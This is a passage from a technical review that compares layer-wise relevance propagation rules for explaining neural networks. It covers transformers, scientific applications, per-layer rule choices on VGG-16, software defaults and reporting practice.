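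The treatment of batch normalisation can matter more than the choice of rule. On DenseNet-121, merging the batch normalisation layers raised the removal score of uniform α1β0 on ImageNet from 0.15 to 0.31. Switching from uniform α1β0 to either composite then raised the score only to 0.33. On EfficientNet-B0, merging lowered the score of the α2β1 composite from 0.29 to 0.20. Without merging, that composite would have ranked above both alternatives, so the ranking of rules on such a network also depends on whether these layers are merged.

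## Rule choices in transformers, text models and scientific applications

Most of the comparisons so far used ReLU networks that classify photographs. For other networks, the evidence is mostly which rules people chose and the reasons they gave. This shows that a rule worked for the people who used it, but they seldom tried other rules, so it rarely shows that another rule would have done worse.

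Transformers, the networks behind current language models, need the most new rules. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and combines information across them. The standard rules are designed for weighted sums, so they don't cover attention, which multiplies activations by each other, or layer normalisation, which divides activations by a number computed from them.

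### Multiplying two activations

Attention computes a weight for every pair of tokens, which determines how much one token takes from the other. In matrix form,

$$O=AV,\qquad A=\mathrm{softmax}\big(QK^{\top}/\sqrt d\big)$$

where $V$ holds the content that each token offers, and $A$ holds the attention weights. The queries $Q$ and keys $K$, each of length $d$, also come from the tokens, so both factors of $AV$ depend on the input.

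When an attention weight multiplies a value, gradient times input counts the relevance of the product twice. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the value is 4, and their product has 2 units of relevance. The value receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 units and the weight receives 0.5 × 4 = 2 units, for a total of 4.

The problem of dividing relevance between multiplied factors first arose in LSTMs. These recurrent networks read a text word by word and multiply signals by gates with activations between 0 and 1. Arras and colleagues used the epsilon rule for the weighted sums in their early text classifiers and LSTMs. For the products, they gave all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. A later variant, the half-rule, gives half the relevance to each factor.

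Both solutions returned with transformers. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, treat the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide it equally between the two factors and then propagate the attention weights' half through the softmax to the queries and keys. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, give the formula for an attention weight as

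$$R(A_{ji})=\sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}+\varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp})$$

For a softmax with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, AttnLRP uses a Taylor expansion:

$$R(x_i)=x_i\Big(R(s_i)-s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

In the example, treating attention weights as constants gives 0 units of relevance to the weight and 2 to the value, while AttnLRP gives 1 to each. But the softmax step doesn't conserve relevance. With inputs of 2 and 0, the softmax outputs are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has one unit of relevance and the second has none, the first input receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives nothing, so about three quarters of the relevance is lost.

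The two approaches also explain different things. Treating the attention weights as constants shows which tokens supplied the content, but it gives a token no relevance for increasing the attention on another token.

### Dividing by the size of the activations

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation. It computes both statistics anew for every input, whereas batch normalisation uses fixed statistics after training and can therefore be merged into a neighbouring layer. Doubling all of a token's activations also doubles their standard deviation, so the output stays the same.

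If the score $f$ depends on a token's activations $a_j$ only through such a layer, then $f(ta)=f(a)$ for any positive $t$. Differentiating with respect to $t$ at $t=1$ gives

$$\sum_j a_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}=0$$

The left side is the token's total relevance under gradient times input, so the total is zero whatever the score.

Gradient times input fails to preserve the score even in a simplified layer that only divides by the length of the activation vector. Activations of 3 and 4 have a length of 5, so the layer outputs 0.6 and 0.8. If the score is their sum, 1.4, gradient times input assigns 0.096 to the first activation and −0.096 to the second, for a total of zero. Treating the 5 as a constant gives 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to the score. Ali and colleagues use this solution, and later transformer methods have adopted versions of it.

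Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) show in *HiLRP* what happens when a program misses some of these layers. They studied vision transformers that merge neighbouring patches as they process an image. Their method sorts a network's operations into four types, each with one rule: linear maps, products of two activations, normalisations and gates, and rearrangements. It treats attention weights as constants. They compared HiLRP with AttnLRP applied without rules for the merging steps, using 100 pictures for each network. In the table, pointing is the share of pictures whose most relevant pixel lies on the object, and the sum is the total relevance at the pixels divided by the logit.

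| Network | AttnLRP: pointing | AttnLRP: sum | HiLRP: pointing | HiLRP: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

In four of the AttnLRP maps the relevances sum to zero, but a localisation test doesn't detect this fault because the most relevant pixel is usually still on the object. None of the HiLRP maps sum to zero, though between 23% and 87% of the logit still doesn't reach the pixels. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this loss to the gamma rule in the first layers and say that relevance is conserved exactly only from the output down to the tokens.

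The fault is easy to introduce by accident because timm, a widely used library of vision models, defines its own versions of the normalisation layers, and these can bypass a rule attached to the standard version. HiLRP's program therefore stops if any normalisation layer runs without its rule.

Lee and Millan Arias's program, DynamicLRP, assigns rules to the basic operations in a network's computation graph, such as additions and matrix products, rather than to layer types. With rules for 47 types of operation, it covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 architectures. It scored 1.77 on a removal test with VGG, compared with 1.69 for an existing LRP program.

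Such generality still leaves a choice about how to treat negative relevance. Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing an addition's relevance among its terms in proportion to their absolute size. Suppose a residual connection adds 5 and −3, and the result has a relevance of 2. Their rule gives the two terms 1.25 and 0.75, whereas LRP-0 gives them 5 and −3. Bach and colleagues rejected this kind of sharing by absolute size in 2015 because no term can then count against the prediction.

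### How much the attention rule matters

The few direct comparisons of the two attention rules give mixed results. Nishankar and colleagues found that AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance, while treating attention weights as constant kept 0.82. However, the softmax rule localised objects better on the plain vision transformer ViT-B.

*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules on networks that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. Two of the three networks are language models that receive a cell as a list of gene names sorted by activity. The third, scGPT, takes the activity values directly. The test removes genes once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, then measures the area between the two score curves, where a larger area is better.

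| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, constant attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

Neither attention rule is best on all three networks, but both do far better than gradient times input, which does worse than a random ordering on the two language models. Using a suitable rule for attention and normalisation matters much more here than which suitable rule is used.

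In a second task, a network predicted how a cell responds when an experimenter alters one gene. Replacing AttnLRP with constant attention weights hardly changed the ranking of the genes, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 for two ways of collecting the relevance. However, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made this replacement only in the network's final part, which has two transformer layers, so the difference could be larger in a deep model. The experiment also did not test the choice between epsilon and alpha-beta, because the replacement did not change the rules for the linear layers.

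AttnLRP also has uses beyond explanation. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) apply it to language models that also accept images or sound. At each step of an answer, their method adjusts the keys and values to raise the relevance of the image or sound tokens. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs from 79.8% to 87.9%. The gain suggests that the relevances carry useful information, but Allouche and Keshet don't compare propagation rules.

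### Epsilon for tokens, gamma for pixels

The linear layers of a transformer still need one of the familiar rules. Practitioners tend to use the epsilon rule in language models and the gamma rule in vision transformers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used removal tests to choose a combination of rules for each network. They chose the epsilon rule for both language models, but their combination for scGPT doesn't include it.

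Nishankar and colleagues use γ = 0.25 for all their networks, except in the convolutional layers of EfficientViT, where they use 0.05. They explain that γ = 0 gives noisy pixel maps, and that a larger γ removes noise but introduces a bias towards positive contributions.

Text may need less of this help because a text explanation usually has one number per token, summed over hundreds or thousands of activations, so noise of opposite signs can partly cancel. An image explanation divides each patch's relevance among many pixels, where the noise stays visible. This would explain the difference in practice, but neither group tested it.

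The choice of γ = 0.25 is less well supported than its use across so many networks suggests. On EfficientViT-B2, the total relevance grew sharply as γ approached zero and recovered only at the largest value tried. The location of the most relevant pixel depended on γ in every network. In the removal curves of Binder and colleagues, even γ = 10 was too low for Swin-V2-Tiny, which is related to the Swin-B network in the table above.

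The two groups judged γ by different criteria, which may explain why they disagreed. Nishankar and colleagues relied mainly on localisation, conservation and agreement with Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. They distrusted a common removal-based score because its averages for different methods and networks ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, while scores for single images varied by about 0.23. Their default therefore produces readable maps that locate the object, but it may not be the best at ranking the evidence.

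### Activations below zero

α1β0 is uncommon in transformers, and the algebra gives good reasons to avoid it. The rule's derivation assumes that activations are never negative, as in a ReLU network. Many transformers use the activation function GELU, which multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. GELU outputs can be slightly negative, down to about −0.17. The outputs of layer normalisation are a larger problem, since they are often negative and feed most of the linear layers in a transformer block.

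When an input's activation is negative, a positive weight gives a negative contribution, so formulas that select positive weights differ from formulas that select positive contributions. Suppose a neuron holds one unit of relevance and has three inputs with activations 2, −1 and −1 and weights 1, 1.5 and −1. The contributions are +2, −1.5 and +1.

| Rule | Input contributing +2 | Input contributing −1.5 | Input contributing +1 |
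|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1.33 | −1.00 | 0.67 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25, enlarging positive weights | 1.54 | −1.15 | 0.62 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25, enlarging positive contributions | 1.11 | −0.67 | 0.56 |
| α1β0, keeping positive weights | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| α1β0, keeping positive contributions | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

When α1β0 selects by weight, it loses its advantages. It produces negative relevance, its messages are larger than those of LRP-0, and it ignores an input that raised the sum. The gamma rule also makes the messages larger in this case, although it is meant to make them smaller. HiLRP's published formulas select by weight, so the same problem can occur in any layer that receives negative inputs.

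Selecting by contribution keeps the shares between 0 and 1, but α1β0 still has a problem when there is no ReLU. A neuron with a negative sum can then have relevance, and the rule assigns all of it to the inputs that raised the sum, as it does for a negative logit.

LRP-0 and the epsilon rule use the signed contributions and the signed sum, so neither problem affects them. GELU itself is easy to handle. HiLRP passes the relevance of GELU's output unchanged to its input, which amounts to replacing the derivative with the ratio of output to input. This ratio always lies between 0 and 1.

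### Brain scans and brain waves

Medical researchers have often chosen α1β0 because they want to see every sign of a disease. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) trained a small convolutional network on brain scans from 193 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 151 healthy people. The network classified 88% of the test scans correctly. The researchers focused on β = 0 but also tested β values up to 1.

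They worried that a higher β would hide small affected areas. In its early stages, Alzheimer's disease can damage a small structure surrounded by healthy tissue, and the healthy tissue lowers the disease score. Suppose a neuron that supports the diagnosis sends half its relevance to each of two damaged structures, and a neuron that opposes it sends 40% of its relevance to the structure beside healthy tissue. If one unit of relevance arrives from above, α1β0 gives each structure 0.5. With α2β1 at the upper layer, the structure beside healthy tissue gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the other gets 1, although both are equally damaged.

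This is a sensible argument for using α1β0 to locate signs of disease, but it doesn't show that the healthy tissue was irrelevant to the prediction. Böhle and colleagues also report that healthy people's scans contained very little relevance for Alzheimer's disease. Conservation alone would produce part of this result, since a low disease score leaves little relevance to distribute. The result is therefore weaker evidence of class sensitivity than it appears.

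Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021) chose α2β1 over α1β0 in *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*. Their network used electrical brain recordings (EEG) to identify which of four emotions a person was seeing in a photograph of a face. The 88 participants included 40 with autism. To explain the network's outputs, they used a ready-made composite from the software package iNNvestigate, with the epsilon rule in dense layers and α2β1 in convolutional layers. They also tried the package's α1β0 setting but left it out as "less significant" on their data.

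It isn't clear what was less significant. If the phrase refers to statistical differences between the two groups' heatmaps, the criterion favours a rule that separates the groups, which may not be the rule that best describes the network. Also, the network's large dense layer uses sigmoid activations, for which Ancona and colleagues found the epsilon rule unreliable.

Mayor-Torres and colleagues also tested the explanations by removing the most relevant parts of the recordings and retraining the network. The composite's effect on accuracy differed significantly from that of a random baseline at only a few removal levels. They recommended a squared-gradient method because it was the easiest to implement. Their work uses the mixed setting but offers little support for α2β1 over α1β0.

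### Predicting quantities

Signed relevance has a clearer meaning when a network predicts a quantity, because an input can push the value up or down. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* argues that weather and climate often depend on a balance of opposing effects, and that a rule that favours positive contributions can misrepresent this balance.

Its experiment on the Lorenz-63 system varied the rule in only one layer. With ε = 0.1 in all layers, the relevances had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input. Switching the penultimate layer to the gamma rule left the correlation at 0.95, but switching it to α1β0 lowered it to 0.68. The inputs to that layer come from ReLU neurons, so negative activations can't explain the drop. The comparison is therefore cleaner than the one on artificial graphs, where α1β0 probably failed mainly because of negative inputs.

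The work also compares the relevances with a physical reference computed from the system's known equations. The epsilon and gamma rules agree with this reference much better than α1β0. But the reference is also an input multiplied by a derivative, calculated from the true equations instead of the network. The comparison therefore favours rules that resemble gradient times input, and isn't independent evidence that α1β0 misrepresents the network.

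The zero point of the inputs also affects the explanation. If a researcher subtracts the mean from each variable, a variable at its average value becomes zero and gets no relevance from LRP-0 or the epsilon rule. The explanation then concerns departures from average conditions, which is often what a climate scientist wants.

α1β0 can still be the better choice for some goals. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes work by Hilburn and colleagues (2020), who used α1β0 for a network that estimates radar reflectivity from satellite and lightning data. The output can't be negative, and the researchers cared most about extreme values, so they needed evidence for high values. Hoffman and colleagues (2025) used α1β0 in the convolutional layers and the epsilon rule elsewhere for a network that forecasts the movement of sea ice. Their maps highlighted wind, a known driver, but agreement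 with expectations doesn't mean that another rule would be unsuitable.

### Inputs that are mostly zero

Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, found the alpha-beta rule "quite unstable" with any β other than zero when many inputs or weights were zero, which is a practical reason to avoid α2β1 and similar settings. They trained a network to predict how well about 1,000 organic molecules dissolve in water. Its inputs use one-hot encoding, which represents a category such as the type of atom by a single 1 among zeros.

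The arithmetic of a single neuron suggests why. Suppose a neuron has a bias of +1 and only two inputs, carbon with a weight of 0.5 and nitrogen with a weight of −0.3. For each unit of relevance the neuron holds, α2β1 sends 2 units to a carbon atom, because its contribution is positive, and −1 to a nitrogen atom, because its contribution is negative. Replacing carbon with nitrogen changes the total from 2 to −1, unless the program also assigns a share of the relevance to the bias. L1 regularisation, a training method that sets many weights to exactly zero, makes neurons whose inputs contribute with only one sign more common.

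Baldassarre and Azizpour switched to the epsilon rule with ε = 10⁻¹⁶, which is practically the same as LRP-0. The resulting maps showed positive relevance for the molecules' OH groups and negative relevance for their carbon rings, which matches what chemists know about solubility. In a second task, which simulated the spread of an infection, they encoded yes-or-no features as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. A feature with the value 0 can't receive relevance under these rules, so with the 1 and 0 encoding the maps could not have shown "not immune" as a reason for an infection.

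The formulas printed in application papers don't always match the code used. Baldassarre and Azizpour's formula for the epsilon rule includes only positive contributions, so it could not have produced maps with both positive and negative relevance from a single output. Mayor-Torres and colleagues print a plus sign between the two terms of the alpha-beta rule, so their settings of 2 for alpha and 1 for beta would triple the relevance at each layer. In both cases, the published code or the software package is a better guide to the rule that produced the maps.

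## Choosing a rule for each layer

The comparisons so far show that the same rule can help in one part of a network and do harm in another, and they don't identify one best rule. Practitioners were already choosing rules based on a layer's position before most of that evidence existed.

### How the advice changed

In 2015, Bach and colleagues applied one formula to every layer and left the choice to the user. In 2017, Montavon and colleagues recommended α1β0 in the hidden layers, or α2β1 if the heatmaps were too diffuse or negative relevance was needed, with the z-B or w-squared rule at the input. They suggested trying a larger set of rules, and using pixel-flipping to select one for each layer, only if neither setting worked.

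By 2019, choosing a rule for each layer had become the normal approach. The overview *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* made this choice one of its four topics. The code that Montavon published with it uses LRP-0 near the output, then the epsilon rule, then the gamma rule, and the z-B rule at the pixels. In the same year, Kohlbrenner and colleagues described a similar composite as current best practice, with LRP-0 or a small epsilon in the dense layers, the alpha-beta rule in the convolutions, and usually the flat or z-B rule at the input. They noted that this practice rested on "humanly observed evidence alone", so they measured localisation.

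Samek and colleagues suggest the older default, α1β0 in every hidden layer, as a first try on an unfamiliar ReLU network because it has no parameter to set. They used it for the image part of a Relation Network, where it had done better in quantitative tests than a composite of the alpha-beta and epsilon rules. A composite is a good starting point for most image classifiers, but it has to be tested on each network.

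### Why the position of a layer matters

VGG-16 has two hidden dense layers of 4,096 neurons each, or about four neurons for each of its 1,000 classes. Each neuron therefore affects many classes, raising some scores and lowering others, and much of the class information lies in the signs of its weights. LRP-0 and the epsilon rule preserve those signs. The network also has only three dense layers, including the output, so the noise from LRP-0 builds up little. Samek and colleagues reserve LRP-0 for simple functions like the one these layers compute.

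The convolutions apply the same filters across the image, at 784 positions in the fourth block and 50,176 in the first. Many responses are weak, and stacking many such layers shatters the gradient. In the upper convolutions, the epsilon rule removes most of the relevance of neurons whose contributions nearly cancel and keeps that of the strong detectors. For the lower convolutions, Samek and colleagues prefer the gamma and alpha-beta rules, which in effect assign relevance to a group of pixels as a whole.

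The pixels need their own rule because their values can be negative after normalisation. If users only need to see which region is relevant, they can replace the z-B rule with the flat rule, and apply it to higher layers as well to make the map coarser. Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared maps with no flat layers, with the flat rule in the three lowest convolutional layers, and with the flat rule in all the convolutional layers. The maps with no flat layers showed local features such as fur, while those with the flat rule in every convolutional layer showed only roughly where the animal was. The flat rule doesn't suit dense layers, where it would spread each neuron's relevance evenly over the entire layer below.

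### VGG-16 block by block

Montavon's code assigns these rules to the 13 convolutions and three dense layers of VGG-16:

| Layers | Rule | Parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Three dense layers | LRP-0 | None |
| Blocks 4 and 5 (six convolutions) | Epsilon | ε = 0.25 × root mean square of the layer's sums |
| Rest of block 1, blocks 2 and 3 (six convolutions) | Gamma | γ = 0.25 |
| First convolution | z-B | Limits of the normalised pixels |

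The pixel limits differ between colour channels. The code subtracts a mean of 0.485 from the red channel and divides by 0.229, so black becomes −2.12 and full red becomes 2.25. The limits are −2.04 and 2.43 for green, and −1.80 and 2.64 for blue. If the limits were set to 0 and 1 instead, many of the actual pixel values would fall outside them.

Montavon demonstrates the assignment on a photograph of a castle. The logits include 11.03 for "castle", 9.52 for "church", 9.40 for "monastery" and 7.10 for "street sign". The castle's outline receives positive relevance, while a traffic sign and a roof on the left receive negative relevance. Negative relevance is plausible for the sign, which supports a rival class, but a removal test would be needed to confirm it.

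The epsilon here is large enough to absorb much of the relevance. A neuron whose sum equals the root mean square passes on 1/1.25, or 80%, of its relevance. The code also applies the epsilon rule to the two pooling layers in blocks 4 and 5, so a path through eight such neurons keeps 17% of its relevance. The pixels' total can therefore be far below 11.03 even if the program is correct.

The search over gamma values on VGG-13 supports the rules assigned to the lowest and highest layers, but there is less evidence for using epsilon rather than gamma in blocks 4 and 5.

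### What happens when the rules change places

Swapping the top two rules would put epsilon in the dense layers and LRP-0 in blocks 4 and 5. The swap hardly matters at the output layer, where only one neuron has relevance, so epsilon multiplies the whole map by the same factor, $z/(z+\varepsilon)$. In the two hidden dense layers, epsilon shrinks the messages of weakly active neurons, which may remove some class detail.

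The larger problem is in the convolutions. For example, a neuron might have $P=4$ and $N=3.6$ in a layer where the root mean square of the sums is 4, so that ε is 1. The epsilon rule gives this neuron an effective alpha of 4/1.4, or 2.9, and passes on 29% of its relevance, while LRP-0 gives it an effective alpha of 10 and passes on all of it. With LRP-0, more of the gradient's noise therefore reaches the lower blocks, where the gamma rule can't separate it from useful relevance.

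Using a rule that favours positive contributions in the top layers does more harm. With α1β0 in the dense layers, the maps for different classes become similar before they reach the convolutions. Kohlbrenner and colleagues saw the same pattern in their heatmaps, which lost the object's location when the alpha-beta rule was used in the upper layers. In the lower layers, the rule avoided the noise of shattered gradients. Montavon and colleagues had also noticed in 2017 that LRP spreads relevance over too many neurons in dense layers, and they advised using networks with few such layers.

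### Preparing the network

**Batch normalisation.** After training, a batch-normalisation layer subtracts a fixed mean $m$, divides by a fixed standard deviation $s$, multiplies by a learned scale $g$ and adds a learned shift $h$. If it directly follows a convolution with weights $w$ and bias $b$, one layer can do the work of both:

$$w'=\frac{g}{s}\,w,\qquad b'=\frac{g}{s}\,(b-m)+h$$

Merging the normalisation into the convolution leaves the network's outputs the same but may change its heatmaps. Suppose a convolution has contributions of +3 and −1, which sum to 2, and the normalisation multiplies by −1 and adds 3, giving 1. In the merged layer the contributions are −3 and +1 with a bias of 3, so the first input lowers the output and the second raises it. A program that skips the normalisation and applies α1β0 to the original convolution gives all the relevance to the first input.

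*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) presents Zennit, an LRP package for PyTorch that can merge these layers temporarily. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* warns against saving the model while the merge is active, because the file would contain the altered weights. In the Relation Network, a ReLU separates each convolution from its normalisation layer, so the normalisation has to be merged into the layer after it. Comparing the logits before and after merging will reveal most mistakes. The heatmaps are also worth testing with and without merging, since merging lowered the removal score of one composite on EfficientNet-B0.

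**Biases.** Keeping the bias in the denominator is safer for LRP-0 and the epsilon rule, because it prevents relevance from blowing up when a large bias keeps a neuron active. It also helps the gamma rule. In the earlier example, a neuron with $P=4$, $N=5$ and a bias of +2 had a denominator of zero at γ = 0.25 because the program left out the bias. Montavon's code includes the bias and multiplies it by $1+\gamma$ like any other positive term, so the denominator is $1.25\times(4+2)-5=2.5$. With this treatment, the effective alpha of an active neuron stays below $1+1/\gamma$, but the bias absorbs some relevance.

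By default, Zennit and the R package innsight send all of a max-pooling unit's relevance to its largest input, while Montavon's code shares it among the inputs. VGG-16 has five pooling layers, so two programs that use the same rules in the other layers can still produce visibly different maps.

The backward pass should start from the logit, before the softmax. Several of Zennit's code examples start with one unit of relevance at every output, which explains all the classes at once. To explain one class, the user has to set the other outputs to zero. Starting with one unit instead of the logit then changes only the scale of the map, and its sign if the logit is negative. To explain the difference between two classes, however, the user needs the actual logits, because starting with +1 and −1 would change the relative weights of the classes.

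### Setting epsilon, gamma and beta

The same epsilon can be negligible in one layer and very large in another, so it should depend on the typical size of the sums in each layer. The table shows how much relevance a neuron passes on in a layer whose sums have a root mean square of 4.

| Epsilon | Sum of 0.1 | Sum of 1 | Sum of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 (Zennit's default) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
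| 0.01 (innsight's default) | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 (0.25 × root mean square) | 9% | 50% | 89% |

Zennit's default epsilon only prevents division by zero, so the rule is practically LRP-0. That suits the dense layers but won't reduce noise in a heatmap. To filter out noise, a user can start with an epsilon of 0.1 or 0.25 times the root mean square, which in Zennit requires supplying a function instead of a fixed number. The program should calculate the root mean square separately for each input. If it averages over a batch, as Montavon's example for handwritten digits does, a heatmap can depend on the other images in the batch.

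Montavon's code adds epsilon with a plus sign even when the sum is negative. This causes no trouble in VGG-16, but it can in a residual network or a transformer.

The ceiling on the effective alpha is a useful guide for choosing γ. It is 5 at γ = 0.25, 2 at γ = 1 and 1.1 at γ = 10. For a convolutional network, reasonable first candidates are γ = 0.25, 1 and 10 in the lower convolutions, and γ = 0.25 or the epsilon rule in the upper ones. Vision transformers may need much larger values, as Swin-V2-Tiny did.

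Beta should start at 0, because any higher value lets absolute relevance grow with depth. Even at β = 0.25, absolute relevance can grow by a factor of 58 over ten convolutions if positive and negative relevance don't cancel. Setting β to 1 is worth trying on VGG-like networks when the relevance map is too diffuse, but the evidence from EfficientNets is against it.

### Choosing among candidates without choosing the prettiest map

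A heatmap with crisp outlines looks convincing even if it shows little more than the edges in the picture. A removal test provides a criterion that doesn't depend on taste:

1. Write down a short list of candidates, including gradient times input and a random order as baselines, before looking at any heatmaps.
2. Set aside two groups of inputs that the network wasn't trained on, one for tuning and one for the final test. Include wrong predictions and pictures with several objects.
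3. Fix the size of the removed patches and the replacement value. Using two replacements, such as a blur and the average colour, shows whether the ranking depends on that choice.
4. Run the test for each candidate and each tuning input, and record the area under the score curve. For text, Montavon and colleagues describe removing a word by setting its embedding (the numbers that represent it) to zero.
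5. Compare candidates input by input. If the average difference is small relative to its standard error, prefer the rule with fewer parameters.
6. Run the chosen rule and the baselines once on the final group, and report that result.

The final group matters because a long search can find a good score by luck. If all 1,296 gamma combinations in the search on VGG-13 were equally good and their measured scores varied independently, the best one would still score about three standard errors above the average. With twelve candidates, this advantage would be about half as large. In both cases, scoring the winner on a fresh set of inputs removes it.

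If the explanation will also be used to find evidence against a prediction, a second run should start with the most negative features. A second backward pass from another class is also needed.

### First choices for common situations

| Situation | First choice | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar ReLU network, quick look | α1β0 in every hidden layer | See whether the map changes with the class |
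| Shallow ReLU network | Epsilon rule in every layer | Halve ε; the map should change little |
| Deep convolutional network | LRP-0 or epsilon in dense layers, gamma or α1β0 in convolutions, z-B at the pixels | Explain a second class; the maps should differ |
| Transformer | Special rules for attention and normalisation; epsilon for text, gamma for images | Compare total relevance before and after each normalisation layer |
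| Two rival classes | Start from both logits, the rival's with a minus sign; LRP-0 at the output | Remove the negative regions; the gap should widen |
| Signed evidence for one score | LRP-0 or epsilon at the output; below it, epsilon if shallow or gamma if deep | Remove the negative regions; the score should rise |

In a deep residual network with a single dense layer, applying LRP-0 to that layer and α1β0 to all the convolutions may preserve too little class information. A sensible next step is to try the epsilon rule in the last group of convolutions, as in VGG-16.

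### What the software does by default

Zennit has five ready-made LRP composites for convolutional networks. iNNvestigate, a package for Keras and TensorFlow, has similar ones, including the composite that Mayor-Torres and colleagues used on brain recordings. innsight applies LRP-0 to every layer by default.

| Package and setting | First layer | Other convolutions | Dense layers |
|---|---|---|---|
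| Zennit, EpsilonPlus | α1β0 | α1β0 | Epsilon |
| Zennit, EpsilonPlusFlat | Flat | α1β0 | Epsilon |
| Zennit, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | α2β1 | α2β1 | Epsilon |
| Zennit, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | Flat | α2β1 | Epsilon |
| Zennit, EpsilonGammaBox | z-B | Gamma, γ = 0.25 | Epsilon |
| iNNvestigate, composite for brain recordings | α2β1 | α2β1 | Epsilon |
| innsight, default | LRP-0 | LRP-0 | LRP-0 |

EpsilonGammaBox is closest to Montavon's assignment, but on VGG-16 it uses gamma in blocks 4 and 5, where Montavon uses a large epsilon. To reproduce his version, a Zennit user has to assign rules to layers by name. innsight can assign rules by layer type, which isn't enough to treat upper and lower convolutions differently.

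A default may also differ from what its name suggests. If a user selects the alpha-beta rule without giving parameters, Zennit uses α2β1, but innsight sets alpha to 0.5. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* writes the rule with α + β = 1, so innsight's default is the old setting α = β = ½, which the newer form of the rule excludes. For a neuron with 2 units of relevance and contributions of +3, +1 and −2, this setting gives the inputs 0.75, 0.25 and 1 units. The input that lowered the sum receives as much positive relevance as the other two together. In innsight, setting alpha to 1 gives α1β0, and setting it to 2 gives α2β1.

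Zennit replaces PyTorch's gradient computation. If no rule matches a layer, the layer keeps its ordinary gradient and Zennit gives no warning. The ordinary gradient is correct for operations such as concatenation and cropping, but it may be wrong for a custom normalisation or attention layer. Users should list every layer and the rule it received before trusting a preset on a new architecture.

### What to report

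Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution methods in general. They cite a comparison of six such methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For LRP, a reader needs the following to reproduce and interpret a heatmap:

- the software and its version, and the rule and parameters for every layer, with the formula for alpha and beta
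- whether epsilon is a fixed number or a fraction of the typical sum
- the treatment of batch normalisation, biases and pooling
- the class explained and the relevance at which the backward pass started
- the share of the starting relevance that reached the input
- the way the map was drawn, including how colour channels were combined and whether negative values were removed
- the candidates tried, the removal test used to choose among them, and the result on the final group of inputs

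The colouring of a relevance map can change its meaning. For their question-answering network, Samek and colleagues add up the relevances for each word and colour the word by the absolute value of the sum, so the colour doesn't show whether the word supported the answer or counted against it.

The written description should also be checked against the code. Montavon's handwritten-digit example describes LRP-0 at the top layer and the epsilon rule just below it. But the network has only three layers of weights, and the loop applies the epsilon rule to the top one and never uses LRP-0. At the output, epsilon only rescales each map, so the error is harmless, but the same error one layer lower would change the explanation.
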